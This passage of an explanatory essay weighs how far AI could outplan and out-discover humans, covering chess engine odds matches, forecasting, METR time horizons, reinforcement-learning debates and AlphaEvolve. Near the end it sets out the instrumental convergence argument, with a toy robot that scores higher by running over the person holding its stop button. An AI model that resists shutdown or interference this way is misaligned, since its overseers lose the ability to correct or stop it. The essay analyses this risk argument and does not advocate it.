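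Even on Anthropic's account, Claude relied on experiments by other people, who had collected and sequenced the DNA. In 2022, a separate team that wasn't studying this system had published measurements of the RNA that one of these viruses makes during an infection. As Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* explains, Anthropic's researchers found in those measurements that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules. That supports a modest version of Yudkowsky's point, because the answer had been in published data for years.

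After the reanalysis, Anthropic's scientists still had to put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria to confirm that they produce RNA. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work is in getting from an "interesting pattern" to "useful knowledge".

### How much faster could research go?

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei asks what extra intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence, adapting a concept economists use to measure how much a business gains from one more worker or machine. An air force with no spare planes gains nothing from another pilot, and a laboratory waiting for cells to grow gains little from another genius. Besides slow experiments, Amodei lists missing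 data, chaotic systems, laws and human habits, and the limits of physics as factors that limit what intelligence can achieve.

Amodei still expects high returns to intelligence in biology. Researchers described the CRISPR repeats in 1987 but did not turn the system into a gene-editing tool until 2012, and he thinks more talent could have shortened delays like that. He predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, which would require progress to be about ten times faster. His company sells AI, so he has an interest in the optimistic answer.

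Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 80 of them spent thinking and 20 waiting for experiments. If thinking became instant, the project would still take 20 weeks, so it could go at most five times as fast. Thinking a hundred times faster already gives a speed-up of 4.8, and a further million times would add only 0.2. But if better thinking also halves the experiments needed, the wait falls to 10 weeks and the limit rises to tenfold. In general:

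speed-up = 1 ÷ (e × f + (1 − e) ÷ s)

Here e is the share of time that experiments take now, f is the fraction of them that researchers would still need, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. With instant thinking, the last term disappears and the limit is 1 ÷ (e × f):

| Share of time spent on experiments | All still needed | Half needed | A tenth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times | 10 times | 50 times |
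| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 20 times |
| 80% | 1.25 times | 2.5 times | 12.5 times |

Amodei predicts a speed-up of about ten times. If experiments take half of the time in biology, AI would have to eliminate all of the thinking time and four fifths of the experiment time to achieve that. AlphaFold has probably done better than that for protein shapes, but new medicines are harder. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so companies test about ten for each success. An AI that raised the success rate to one in two would cut that number to two, but each trial would still take years.

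A superintelligence could also shorten the wait by running experiments in parallel. With enough funding, a thousand laboratories can test a thousand alloys in the time it takes to test one. This doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last, and adding more mice doesn't shorten a two-year study of how they age.

Bryan Cantrill, who co-founded the computer maker Oxide, goes further, arguing that physical engineering is too complex for AI to do better than human teams, who succeed through teamwork, character and resilience. Shapira (2025) completely disagrees in *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering*. The bottleneck calculation doesn't support Cantrill, because human teams also have to wait for tests, and an AI that needed half as many would finish first.

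The calculation works best when researchers already know roughly which experiments a project needs. A drug company can estimate e from its past trials, but nobody in 1844 could have estimated it for an electronic computer.

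## How much better than humans could a planner be?

Board games are a good place to start measuring how much better than humans a planner could be. A chess player can see the whole position and knows all the rules, whereas someone who wanted to build a computer in 1844 lacked facts. So a chess player who beats an equally well-informed opponent does it by thinking better.

### How far ahead do people plan?

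In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a larger variant of noughts and crosses. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. Newcomers can learn the rules in a minute, but the game has about 12 million billion possible positions, too many to memorize.

The researchers estimated how far ahead people were looking from the moves they chose. They built a computer model that picks a move roughly as follows:

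1. It gives the position a quick score by counting patterns on the board.
2. It imagines promising moves and the opponent's replies, extending whichever line currently looks best for both sides.
3. It drops moves that look bad.
4. It randomly overlooks some patterns, as a distracted person would.

The researchers then adjusted the model's settings until it played like a particular person. The fitted models predicted about 41% of moves they hadn't seen. When observers watched clips of games and guessed whether people or models were playing, they were right only 55% of the time. Planning depth is the length of the best line the model finds, counting both players' moves.

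The best-fitting depth was 4 to 6 moves, of which two or three are the player's own. This may be too high, because the model tends to keep searching after it has found the move it will choose, and it plans the later moves only loosely. Players' accounts and some earlier studies suggest smaller numbers.

Thirty people then played against computers over five sessions. Their depth grew by about one move, and they gained about 90 points of Elo, the rating system that chess players use. An Elo gap of d points predicts the stronger player's average score, with a draw counting as half a win:

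expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

By this formula, the players at the end would have scored about 63% against themselves at the beginning. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute about 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning, which alone would give them a score of 55%. They attribute another 46 to better attention.

Planning further ahead doesn't always help. In another experiment, people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They looked further ahead when they had more time but played no better, possibly because they also overlooked more.

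Psychologists have argued for decades about whether experts mainly search deeper or mainly recognize more patterns. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023), a commentary on the study, discusses this debate. Both explanations can be true. Stronger players were also better at remembering the patterns that matter, and someone who spots those patterns quickly has time to check more moves.

The study suggests that a machine could plan better than people by searching further and by not missing things that are already on the board. It can't show how deeply the best humans plan, because its thirty volunteers were far from masters after five sessions.

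### How far ahead of people are chess engines?

Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated chess player, had a classical rating of 2823 in August 2026, according to ChessTV's *World ranking* (2026). Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, has an estimated rating of about 3650. If both ratings were on the same scale, Carlsen would score less than one point in a hundred games against Stockfish.

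Human and engine ratings aren't quite on the same scale, because engines get their ratings by playing other engines. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives the same version of Stockfish a rating of 4093 in one kind of chess with shuffled starting positions and 3829 in another. The ratings show that engines are far ahead of humans, but they don't measure the gap reliably.

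A more direct way to measure the gap is to give the human extra pieces. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine based on the ideas behind DeepMind's AlphaZero. Several people working independently of the main Leela project have trained special versions of it to start games with a piece missing. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs these versions as public opponents on his home computers. These are some of the results:

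| What Leela gave up | Time per player | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds per move | Aleksandr Lenderman | Leela won 14, drew 2, lost 2 |
| Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds per move | Awonder Liang | Leela won 6, drew 4, lost 0 |
| Knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | Hikaru Nakamura | Leela won 14–2 |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds per move | Hikaru Nakamura | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
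| Queen, for one of the opponent's knights | 3 minutes, plus 1 second per move | Jeffery Xiong | Leela lost 20–14 |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds per move | Strong players in Jerusalem | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |

Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports the Lenderman match, and its *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports the Liang games. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives the results for Nakamura, one of the three highest-rated players in the world. It also reports that he drew a match at even faster speeds when Leela started without its queen.

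Queen-for-knight odds are close to the limit. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. International masters and grandmasters played over 400 games at the slowest permitted speed, and only Xiong did so. The runner-up lost 32–25.

These were fast games, and people do much better when they have time to think. In Jerusalem, the players who faced Leela without a rook had an average rating of 2166, far below a grandmaster's, but they still scored 9 of the 31 points. Kaufman estimates in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) that a player would need a rating of about 2400 to score 50% in slow games at rook odds, and about 2600 at knight odds. If he is right, Carlsen would score nearly 80% in slow games with an extra knight, by the Elo formula.

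Joel Benjamin's slow match supports the same conclusion. Benjamin, a grandmaster, had an extra knight against Leela. According to a message in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), he was leading 4–3 before the last of eight games, so he could no longer lose the match.

Leela's advantage is therefore large but finite. Against a strong grandmaster with hours to think, it is worth roughly a knight, and a big enough head start overcomes it. In blitz, part of the advantage comes from speed rather than better planning. But in Jerusalem, Leela was also playing at blitz speed, with up to a dozen games at a time, so those games don't show how well it could play with 90 minutes per game.

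Kaufman says Leela wins by keeping the position complicated until the human overlooks something, which fits the experiments on planning depth. In Jerusalem, nobody beat it at rook odds with a Stockfish accuracy score below 97%, and some people lost with scores of 90 to 92%. A plan that people can understand can still beat them if it creates ordinary problems faster than they can solve them all.

In chess, people can also learn how a particular machine plays, because a player who loses can start another game. Xiong had a losing record on his first day, and said that many earlier games against the queen-odds version had helped him. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes a win against the knight-odds version with a 250-year-old opening line.

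Nobody knows how much better than Stockfish a chess player could be. The Spectator describes a position that Stockfish rated as almost certainly won for White, although Leela had found a way for Black to avoid losing. The gap between people and engines is only a minimum for how much better than people a chess player could be.

### Why does headroom vary so much?

A planner couldn't play noughts and crosses better than humans, because people can check every line of play. It could play draughts slightly better than the best humans. Marion Tinsley, probably the best human player ever, lost fewer than ten games in over forty years, and in 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

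Chess and Go have too many possibilities for anyone to check them all, but the positions have enough structure that a player who learns more of it plays better. Around the start of 2017, a version of AlphaGo played 60 fast online games against top Go professionals and won them all. Roulette also offers many possible bets, but none is worth making, so a planner can't do better than a human who declines to play.

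How much better a planner could get also depends on how much it can practice. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself during training, and each one ended with an undisputed result. A planner can't test business plans on real companies that many times. It might practice on simulated companies instead, but it would then learn the simulation's inaccuracies along with anything true about business.

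A large average advantage can hide serious weaknesses too. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a superhuman Go program by slowly surrounding its groups in a way it failed to detect. He had no computer help during the games, but researchers had first used another program to find the weakness. A superintelligence with similar weaknesses could outplan people in most contests and still lose to someone who knew how to exploit them.

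### Forecasting and persuasion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think chess is a bad guide to how far AI can surpass humans at most tasks. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that human limits matter enough for AI to far outperform people in only a few real-world tasks. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

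A common measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. If the best estimate anyone could make from the available information is p, and a forecaster says q, then:

expected Brier score = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

Suppose there is a 70% chance that a government will fall this year. A perfect forecaster says 70% and expects a score of 0.21. Someone who says 60% expects 0.22. Almost all of the score comes from uncertainty that neither can remove, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is plausible. But the 70% depends on what information a forecaster can get and use. If a machine could read every local newspaper and discover that the governing coalition had already collapsed, that uncertainty would shrink too.

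ForecastBench, a test from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a model can't have memorized them. In October 2025 the institute reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for the best language model. From the trend in the models' scores, the institute projected that they would match superforecasters around November 2026.

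In 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a tournament in which people and bots forecast the same real events. But luck affects a single tournament, and an AI that beats individual forecasters wouldn't necessarily beat a team. The win weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting but doesn't refute it, because winning one tournament is very different from beating people consistently, as chess engines do.

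Their prediction about persuasion has done worse. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Still, giving money away isn't clearly against someone's interests, since many donors are glad they gave. A threefold advantage can also be small in absolute terms. If a canvasser persuaded 2 people in 100 and a machine persuaded 6, 94 would still say no. The result shows substantial room for improvement in a skill that people practise for a living, but it falls far short of showing that a machine can talk anyone into anything.

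Being good at forecasting or persuasion isn't the same as being good at long-term planning. A forecaster answers questions that other people chose, and most of those questions resolve within months. A planner has to work out which questions matter and what would happen under each of several actions, most of which she will never take. Winning one conversation doesn't show that a persuader can hold a coalition together for five years while rivals try to break it up.

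### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, uses tasks that are closer to projects. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then runs AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
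|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | at least 16 hours |

The first three figures come from METR's January 2026 table, before a correction in March that lowered recent models' results by up to 20%. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the figure for Mythos Preview is a minimum with no useful upper limit. In June, METR published a measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol but said it was not robust. Even with these problems, the horizon has doubled about eight times in three years.

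A task's length is a poor measure of how much foresight it needs. Copying out a long book by hand might take 16 hours and no planning, while deciding whether to move to another country might take an evening but require thinking decades ahead. A programmer on a two-day task can run the code every few minutes and fix whatever breaks, so she never has to plan very far ahead.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for a long plan. A project that needed ten such tasks in a row and couldn't recover from a failure would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. An agent that notices its mistakes and tries again would do much better, so the ability to recover may matter more than the horizon.

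METR's scale also can't measure how far a machine exceeds people, because a person can finish every timed task. A model that completed all of them would have matched human workers, perhaps at greater speed, but the tasks wouldn't test whether it could make plans that no human could.

### Are people already close to general optimizers?

In October 2023 Shapira debated this with Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University who worked on making AI systems do what people want. Shapira later released the recording. In *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, Shapira describes the superintelligence he has in mind as a "goal-to-action mapper", a system that can take any goal and find actions in the physical world that achieve it. Pope called this a bad model of intelligence. He thinks a system's abilities stay close to the data it learned from.

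Shapira asked whether some possible program, running in a data centre, could outmaneuver the whole human race. Pope said such a program "obviously" exists, but he doubted that current methods could find it, and he thought it unclear whether anything could *learn* vastly better than humans do. Shapira objected that a much better optimizer would have to learn whatever it needed along the way. Pope replied that GPT-4 learns new things far better after training than before it, so he wanted to compare systems that start with almost no knowledge.

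Pope's distinction is sound, but humans could be close to the best possible learners and still lose to a machine that had more practice. AlphaZero learned slowly by human standards, needing far more games than any grandmaster has ever played, yet it became a much better player.

The two men disagreed more deeply about how far reasoning can go beyond experience. Shapira argued that beavers evolved to build dams, but nothing in human evolution involved space travel, so people must have reasoned their way to the Moon. Pope answered that most of what a beaver learns is lost when it dies, while people pass on what they learn. Once a species can do that, its abilities should grow much faster than evolution alone would allow. He sees no reason to expect a similar jump from AI.

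Pope's explanation is close to Henrich's, and it weakens the comparison with human evolution. A language model already starts with much of what people have written down, so it can't gain that advantage a second time. But developers can copy what one AI system learns into thousands of others, which human teachers can't do with their students. Pope's argument doesn't rule out that this could be another change in how knowledge accumulates.

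Shapira also proposed a test, which was to make a copy of a strawberry that matches the original cell by cell. Pope expected that within five years AI systems could program as well as the best human in every language, because there is plenty of data about code. He thought those systems probably couldn't copy the strawberry, because there is little relevant data or theory for people or machines to use.

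In his closing statement, Shapira pointed out that the brain runs on about 12 watts and said he expected machines to far surpass it. He said he would change his mind most if he understood why optimization ability wouldn't spread from one domain to the next. Pope admitted he still found it somewhat mysterious how far logical reasoning can take a system beyond its training data.

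## Do AI systems discover by optimizing or by exploring?

Researchers have since tested a narrower version of the question that puzzled Pope. They start with a base model, which has mostly learned to continue text, and train it to get more answers right. Then they check whether it can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

### Training on checkable answers

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which repeats three steps:

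1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight.
2. A verifier gives each answer a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs tests.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

The model explores when it writes several different answers, and training optimizes by making the ones that worked more likely. But training can only do this for answers the model has already written. The model most needs new ideas on problems where every attempt has failed, yet *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these problems offer no successful reasoning to learn from.

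### New abilities or sharper ones?

A model's average score can't show whether it has gained an ability, because it might be able to solve a problem but rarely do so. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256.

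Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. Training raises its success rate on the first problem to 90% but lowers its rate on the second to zero, so the average score on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%. But the trained model can never solve the second problem, however many attempts it gets. With seven attempts at each problem, the base model solves more problems on average than the trained model, and with 50 it almost always solves both.

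Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared open models with up to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

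Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to 25 school maths problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain its success. They also found that a model can gain abilities through distillation, or training on answers from a stronger model. The stronger model supplies approaches that the weaker one would not have tried.

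*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved each of them within 64 attempts. Short training mostly taught the model to format its answers as expected, although longer training also improved its reasoning a little.

Training can remove abilities because it uses so few attempts at each problem. If a model takes the right approach to a problem once in 50 tries, a batch of eight tries will miss it 85% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the model can commit to a wrong approach before the right one turns up. The distance score similarly misled the search in Lehman and Stanley's maze.

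### The case for new abilities

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) think training produces real gains even when the total number of solvable problems falls. They tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Training made some of these solvable but made a larger number of other problems unsolvable, so the total fell. Much of the damage came late in training. On two harder sets of problems, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training data raised the single-attempt score only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

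A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. With a one in a thousand chance per attempt, it would fail that many times in a row about 77% of the time. A second experiment by Chen and colleagues is stronger evidence. They trained the model only on problems it had just failed eight times out of eight, so training could only discourage wrong answers. On the harder problems, the trained model's pass@256 rose above the base model's.

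A refined version of this method raised pass@256 on a 2025 maths competition from 53.3% to 63.3%. On three other sets of problems, it only matched the base model or beat it by less than half a percentage point. Chen and colleagues used one training set and models with about 7 billion weights, so larger systems may behave differently.

Training seems to add more when a model can act and see what happens. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained models to use tools over several rounds, so that each result could inform the next step. The trained model's lead over the base model grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. Training models to copy worked examples from the same data made them lose abilities, so Zhai and Shao attribute the gain to the model's own exploration. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement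 Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a similar advantage, but it shrinks or reverses when the agent gets too few turns.

Improving an existing ability can also amount to gaining a new one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it finishes a 30-step solution about once in 800 attempts. At 95% per step, it finishes about once in five. Without learning any new kind of step, the model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach.

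These results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly selects and strengthens ideas that the base model absorbed from human writing. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the dispute, takes a similar view but adds that training may produce new behaviour near the limit of what a model can already do.

### AlphaEvolve

Instead of training a model to favour what worked, a search can leave the model alone and keep its best results outside it. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind that Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, does this with computer programs:

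1. A person writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and supplies an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and scores it.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its archive. It puts this in a prompt for a language model, along with other programs from the archive and their scores.
3. The language model proposes changes to the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the new program. It can start with easy tests, so that bad programs waste little time.
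5. The archive stores promising programs, and the cycle starts again.

The archive borrows from MAP-Elites, which keeps the best solution of each kind. It also uses "islands", separate populations of programs that evolve mostly on their own. If one island finds a quick improvement that leads to no further progress, programs on the others can keep developing in different directions.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about three quarters of the time and beat it about a fifth of the time.

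Novikov and colleagues also ran AlphaEvolve without evolution, giving the language model the same starting program every time, and it did worse. So building on earlier programs helps, but the test doesn't show how much the variety among those programs contributed, because it removed both the variety and the accumulated improvements.

Stanley could point to the archive and Shapira to the score. AlphaEvolve needs both, but people still choose the problem and write the evaluator.

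### Changing the test during the search

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the evaluator improve along with the programs. They searched for better versions of the software that lets a language model work as a programmer. The search used a benchmark's own tests and an AI reviewer that graded the code. From time to time, a new reviewer replaced the old one if it agreed better with known decisions to accept or reject code.

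The best programmer from this search passed 82.1% of new tasks, compared with 75.0% for the best from a search with a fixed evaluator. Iacob and colleagues report that the two searches performed about equally well at the same cost, but that only the one with changing reviewers kept improving.

Iacob and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment closer to Stanley's idea of stepping stones. AI agents wrote scoring rules for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the researchers then tested whether those agents could write rules that taught it to jump. Three of five runs produced a jumping robot when the search used only plain walking, and all five did when the search put a progressively larger obstacle in the robot's path.

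Nobody had scored the search on jumping, so practising one task helped with another. But people had supplied the growing obstacle, which gives strong guidance to anything that needs to learn to jump. With five runs of each kind, the difference could also be due to chance.

### A filter for novelty

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults in small language models and gave AI agents the looser assignment of inventing training methods to fix them. One fault was sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees.

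Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research and a shared leaderboard, proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour, and got a score based on several public benchmarks. The agents were hill-climbing, since they kept building on whatever scored best.

The agents reduced all ten faults but tried few kinds of method. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

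Chen, Wen and Kirchner then added a novelty filter and repeated the search on two faults. Another AI model searched the web for similar work and rated how surprising each proposal was, from 1 to 100. The agents could test only proposals that scored above 60.

| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the winning method without the filter | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty with the filter | 64 | 66 |
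| Effect of the filter on the benchmark score | Better | About the same |
| Effect of the filter on a separate audit | Worse | Much better |

In the audit, an AI held conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The agents had not optimized for the audit, so it is a better test than the benchmark of whether a method would work elsewhere. The filter helped in the audit only on power seeking, and it had not changed the benchmark score for power seeking.

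This is weak evidence, because it covers only two faults, apparently with one filtered search for each. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested other changes to their system, repeating the same search altered the result by more than the changes did, so the filter's effects could be luck.

Stanley treats survival as evolution's minimum requirement and novelty as what evolution produces beyond it. The filter also reverses this account by making novelty the minimum requirement, and the agents still competed for the highest score.

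Starting with more varied ideas didn't help either. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave each of five agents a different human researcher's idea for making a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick it into giving harmful help. Teams given different ideas began with a wider range of methods than teams that shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. Their final scores were no better than those of teams without human ideas.

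### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, requires exploration. Each environment is a small game with no instructions, so the agent has to try actions, see what they do, and work out how to win. People can solve all the games. The agent's score depends partly on how few actions it needs compared with people, so it can't do well by trying everything.

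| Date in 2026 | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The September score of 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize treats this score as the fair comparison with other models. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context. The gap suggests that part of the difficulty was keeping track of what the agent had already learned.

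This is strong evidence that AI systems can explore an unfamiliar setting efficiently, which they could barely do six months earlier. But the designers gave every game a way to win, and the agent finds out when it has finished a level. Like the gambler with her slot machines, it explores to get a payoff. A test of Stanley's kind of exploration would have no winning state and would measure whether the agent found anything new and worth learning from.

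### Mathematical discoveries

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems that people are still trying to solve, and Thomas Bloom keeps a list of them online. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open ones. Bloom replied that the model had only found published solutions he hadn't known about.

A better-supported success came in January 2026 with Erdős problem 728. GPT-5.2 worked with Aristotle, a system that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The mathematician Terence Tao said that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously, after some feedback on an early attempt. He knew of no earlier published solution. But people first had to work out what Erdős's unclear wording meant.

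In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warns that the results without them could contain errors. One manuscript claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. At a week per manuscript, one mathematician would need about 14 years to check all 722.

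Genewein and colleagues list other results from 2026. One is a proof, also from OpenAI, that the equations for a fluid under an outside force can break down in finite time. Another is a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. They also list what they call "candidate" refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held belief about how long certain problems take to solve.

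Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and decide whether that claim was worth proving. People posed all the problems named here, so solving them is impressive evidence of search within mathematics but little evidence about whether AI can choose good questions.

### Research without an answer key

AI systems have done worse where nobody can write a test for success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

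Two cases are far too few to estimate how often agents fail, and people who have already answered a question their own way may judge other answers harshly. But the agents could handle the part of the job where a program either runs or crashes, and failed where success depended on an expert's opinion of the work as a whole.

Even experts find it hard to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that researchers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. In a follow-up the next year, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out one of the ideas. Reviewers' scores then fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones.

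The model in the 2024 study also repeated itself and produced only about 200 distinct ideas among 4,000 on the same topic. That model is old now, but Cao and Yang cite other analyses that found that AI research ideas cluster around combinations of existing ones.

Larger models may not fix this. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scored models' programs on whether they worked and how much they differed from a standard solution. Some tasks required combining ideas from different fields, and others banned the method a model would normally use. Larger models were much better at combining ideas but only slightly better at working without their usual method. Their programs worked more often but were less varied. The most recent models in the study, such as GPT-5.2, are well behind today's best.

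An AI judge can evaluate work when there is no test for it, though the judge may be wrong. Iacob and colleagues used AI reviewers to guide agents that wrote scientific papers, and the share of papers that a separate AI panel accepted rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. The agents got better at writing papers that AI reviewers accept, but the science may not have improved. To keep reviewers from being too lenient on AI-written papers, the researchers rewarded new reviewers for rejecting papers that earlier ones had accepted.

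### Verifiers and breadth

The clearest successes so far, in programming, mathematics and games, all had a reliable verifier. Cao and Yang observe that AI discovery has advanced fastest where checking is easy and automatic. But these fields also have plenty of training data, and computers can make thousands of attempts in them quickly. Success is also easier to notice there, whereas people might take years to agree that an AI's idea in history or philosophy was excellent.

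Experiments that change only the verifier give better evidence. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had one team of agents optimize a single benchmark for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in a document. The best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. It closed 2% of the gap on one related benchmark the agents had never seen, and made the model worse on another. The agents searched competently, but optimizing for one narrow test led them to a method that didn't generalize.

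Trying many different approaches helps more when a verifier can identify the right answer. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, a base model with hundreds of attempts solved more problems than a trained one, but someone had to pick the right answer out of those attempts. A person who has no verifier and can use only one answer is better off with the trained model, which is right more often on a single attempt.

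The main exception is Claude's search through virus DNA, where a copy of the model noticed an odd pattern that it was not being scored on finding. This case is closest to Stanley's account of discovery, though how much credit Claude deserves is still disputed.

AI systems' success at discovery has therefore been more closely linked to having a reliable way to check results than to exploring broadly, and the strongest systems combine both. Shapira's view fits this record well where people can supply a good test. Stanley's view that discovery depends on a sense of what is interesting matters most where people can't, and AI systems have shown much less success there. Better evidence would come from having an AI repeatedly choose its own questions and asking experts years later which ones were worth pursuing.

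## What does the answer change about catastrophic risk?

AI systems have made most of their discoveries by searching for something that passes a test. The standard argument for catastrophe is about a far more capable system searching for something that passes a test that isn't quite what people wanted.

### Instrumental convergence

The argument has five steps:

1. Engineers build a system that chooses actions by their results and is extremely good at it.
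2. Its goal differs from what people want.
3. Money, computing power, continued operation and freedom from interference would help it with almost any goal.
4. It therefore tries to get these things, and to keep people from switching it off or changing its goal.
5. It succeeds.

The third step is instrumental convergence, the idea that different goals often require the same means. A student who wants to be a surgeon and one who wants to make films could both use more money, and both need to stay alive to reach their goals.

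A system needs very little intelligence to pursue such things. Shapira's *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly* describes a toy model by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. A robot earns points for moving boxes to the finish of a small grid, while a person holds a remote control with a stop button. The robot's program only searches for the moves with the highest score. It hasn't learned anything and has no personality, yet it scores more if the robot runs the person over.

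Suppose the robot could deliver ten boxes, but there is a 30% chance that the person will stop it before it delivers any. If it leaves the person alone, it will deliver seven on average. If it runs the person over, and this takes as long as delivering one box, it will deliver nine. But if the chance of being stopped is only 5%, it will deliver 9.5 on average by leaving the person alone, so it has no reason to run them over. The incentive to resist people therefore depends on how likely they are to interfere and how much time and effort it takes to prevent that.

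### How much better would it have to plan?

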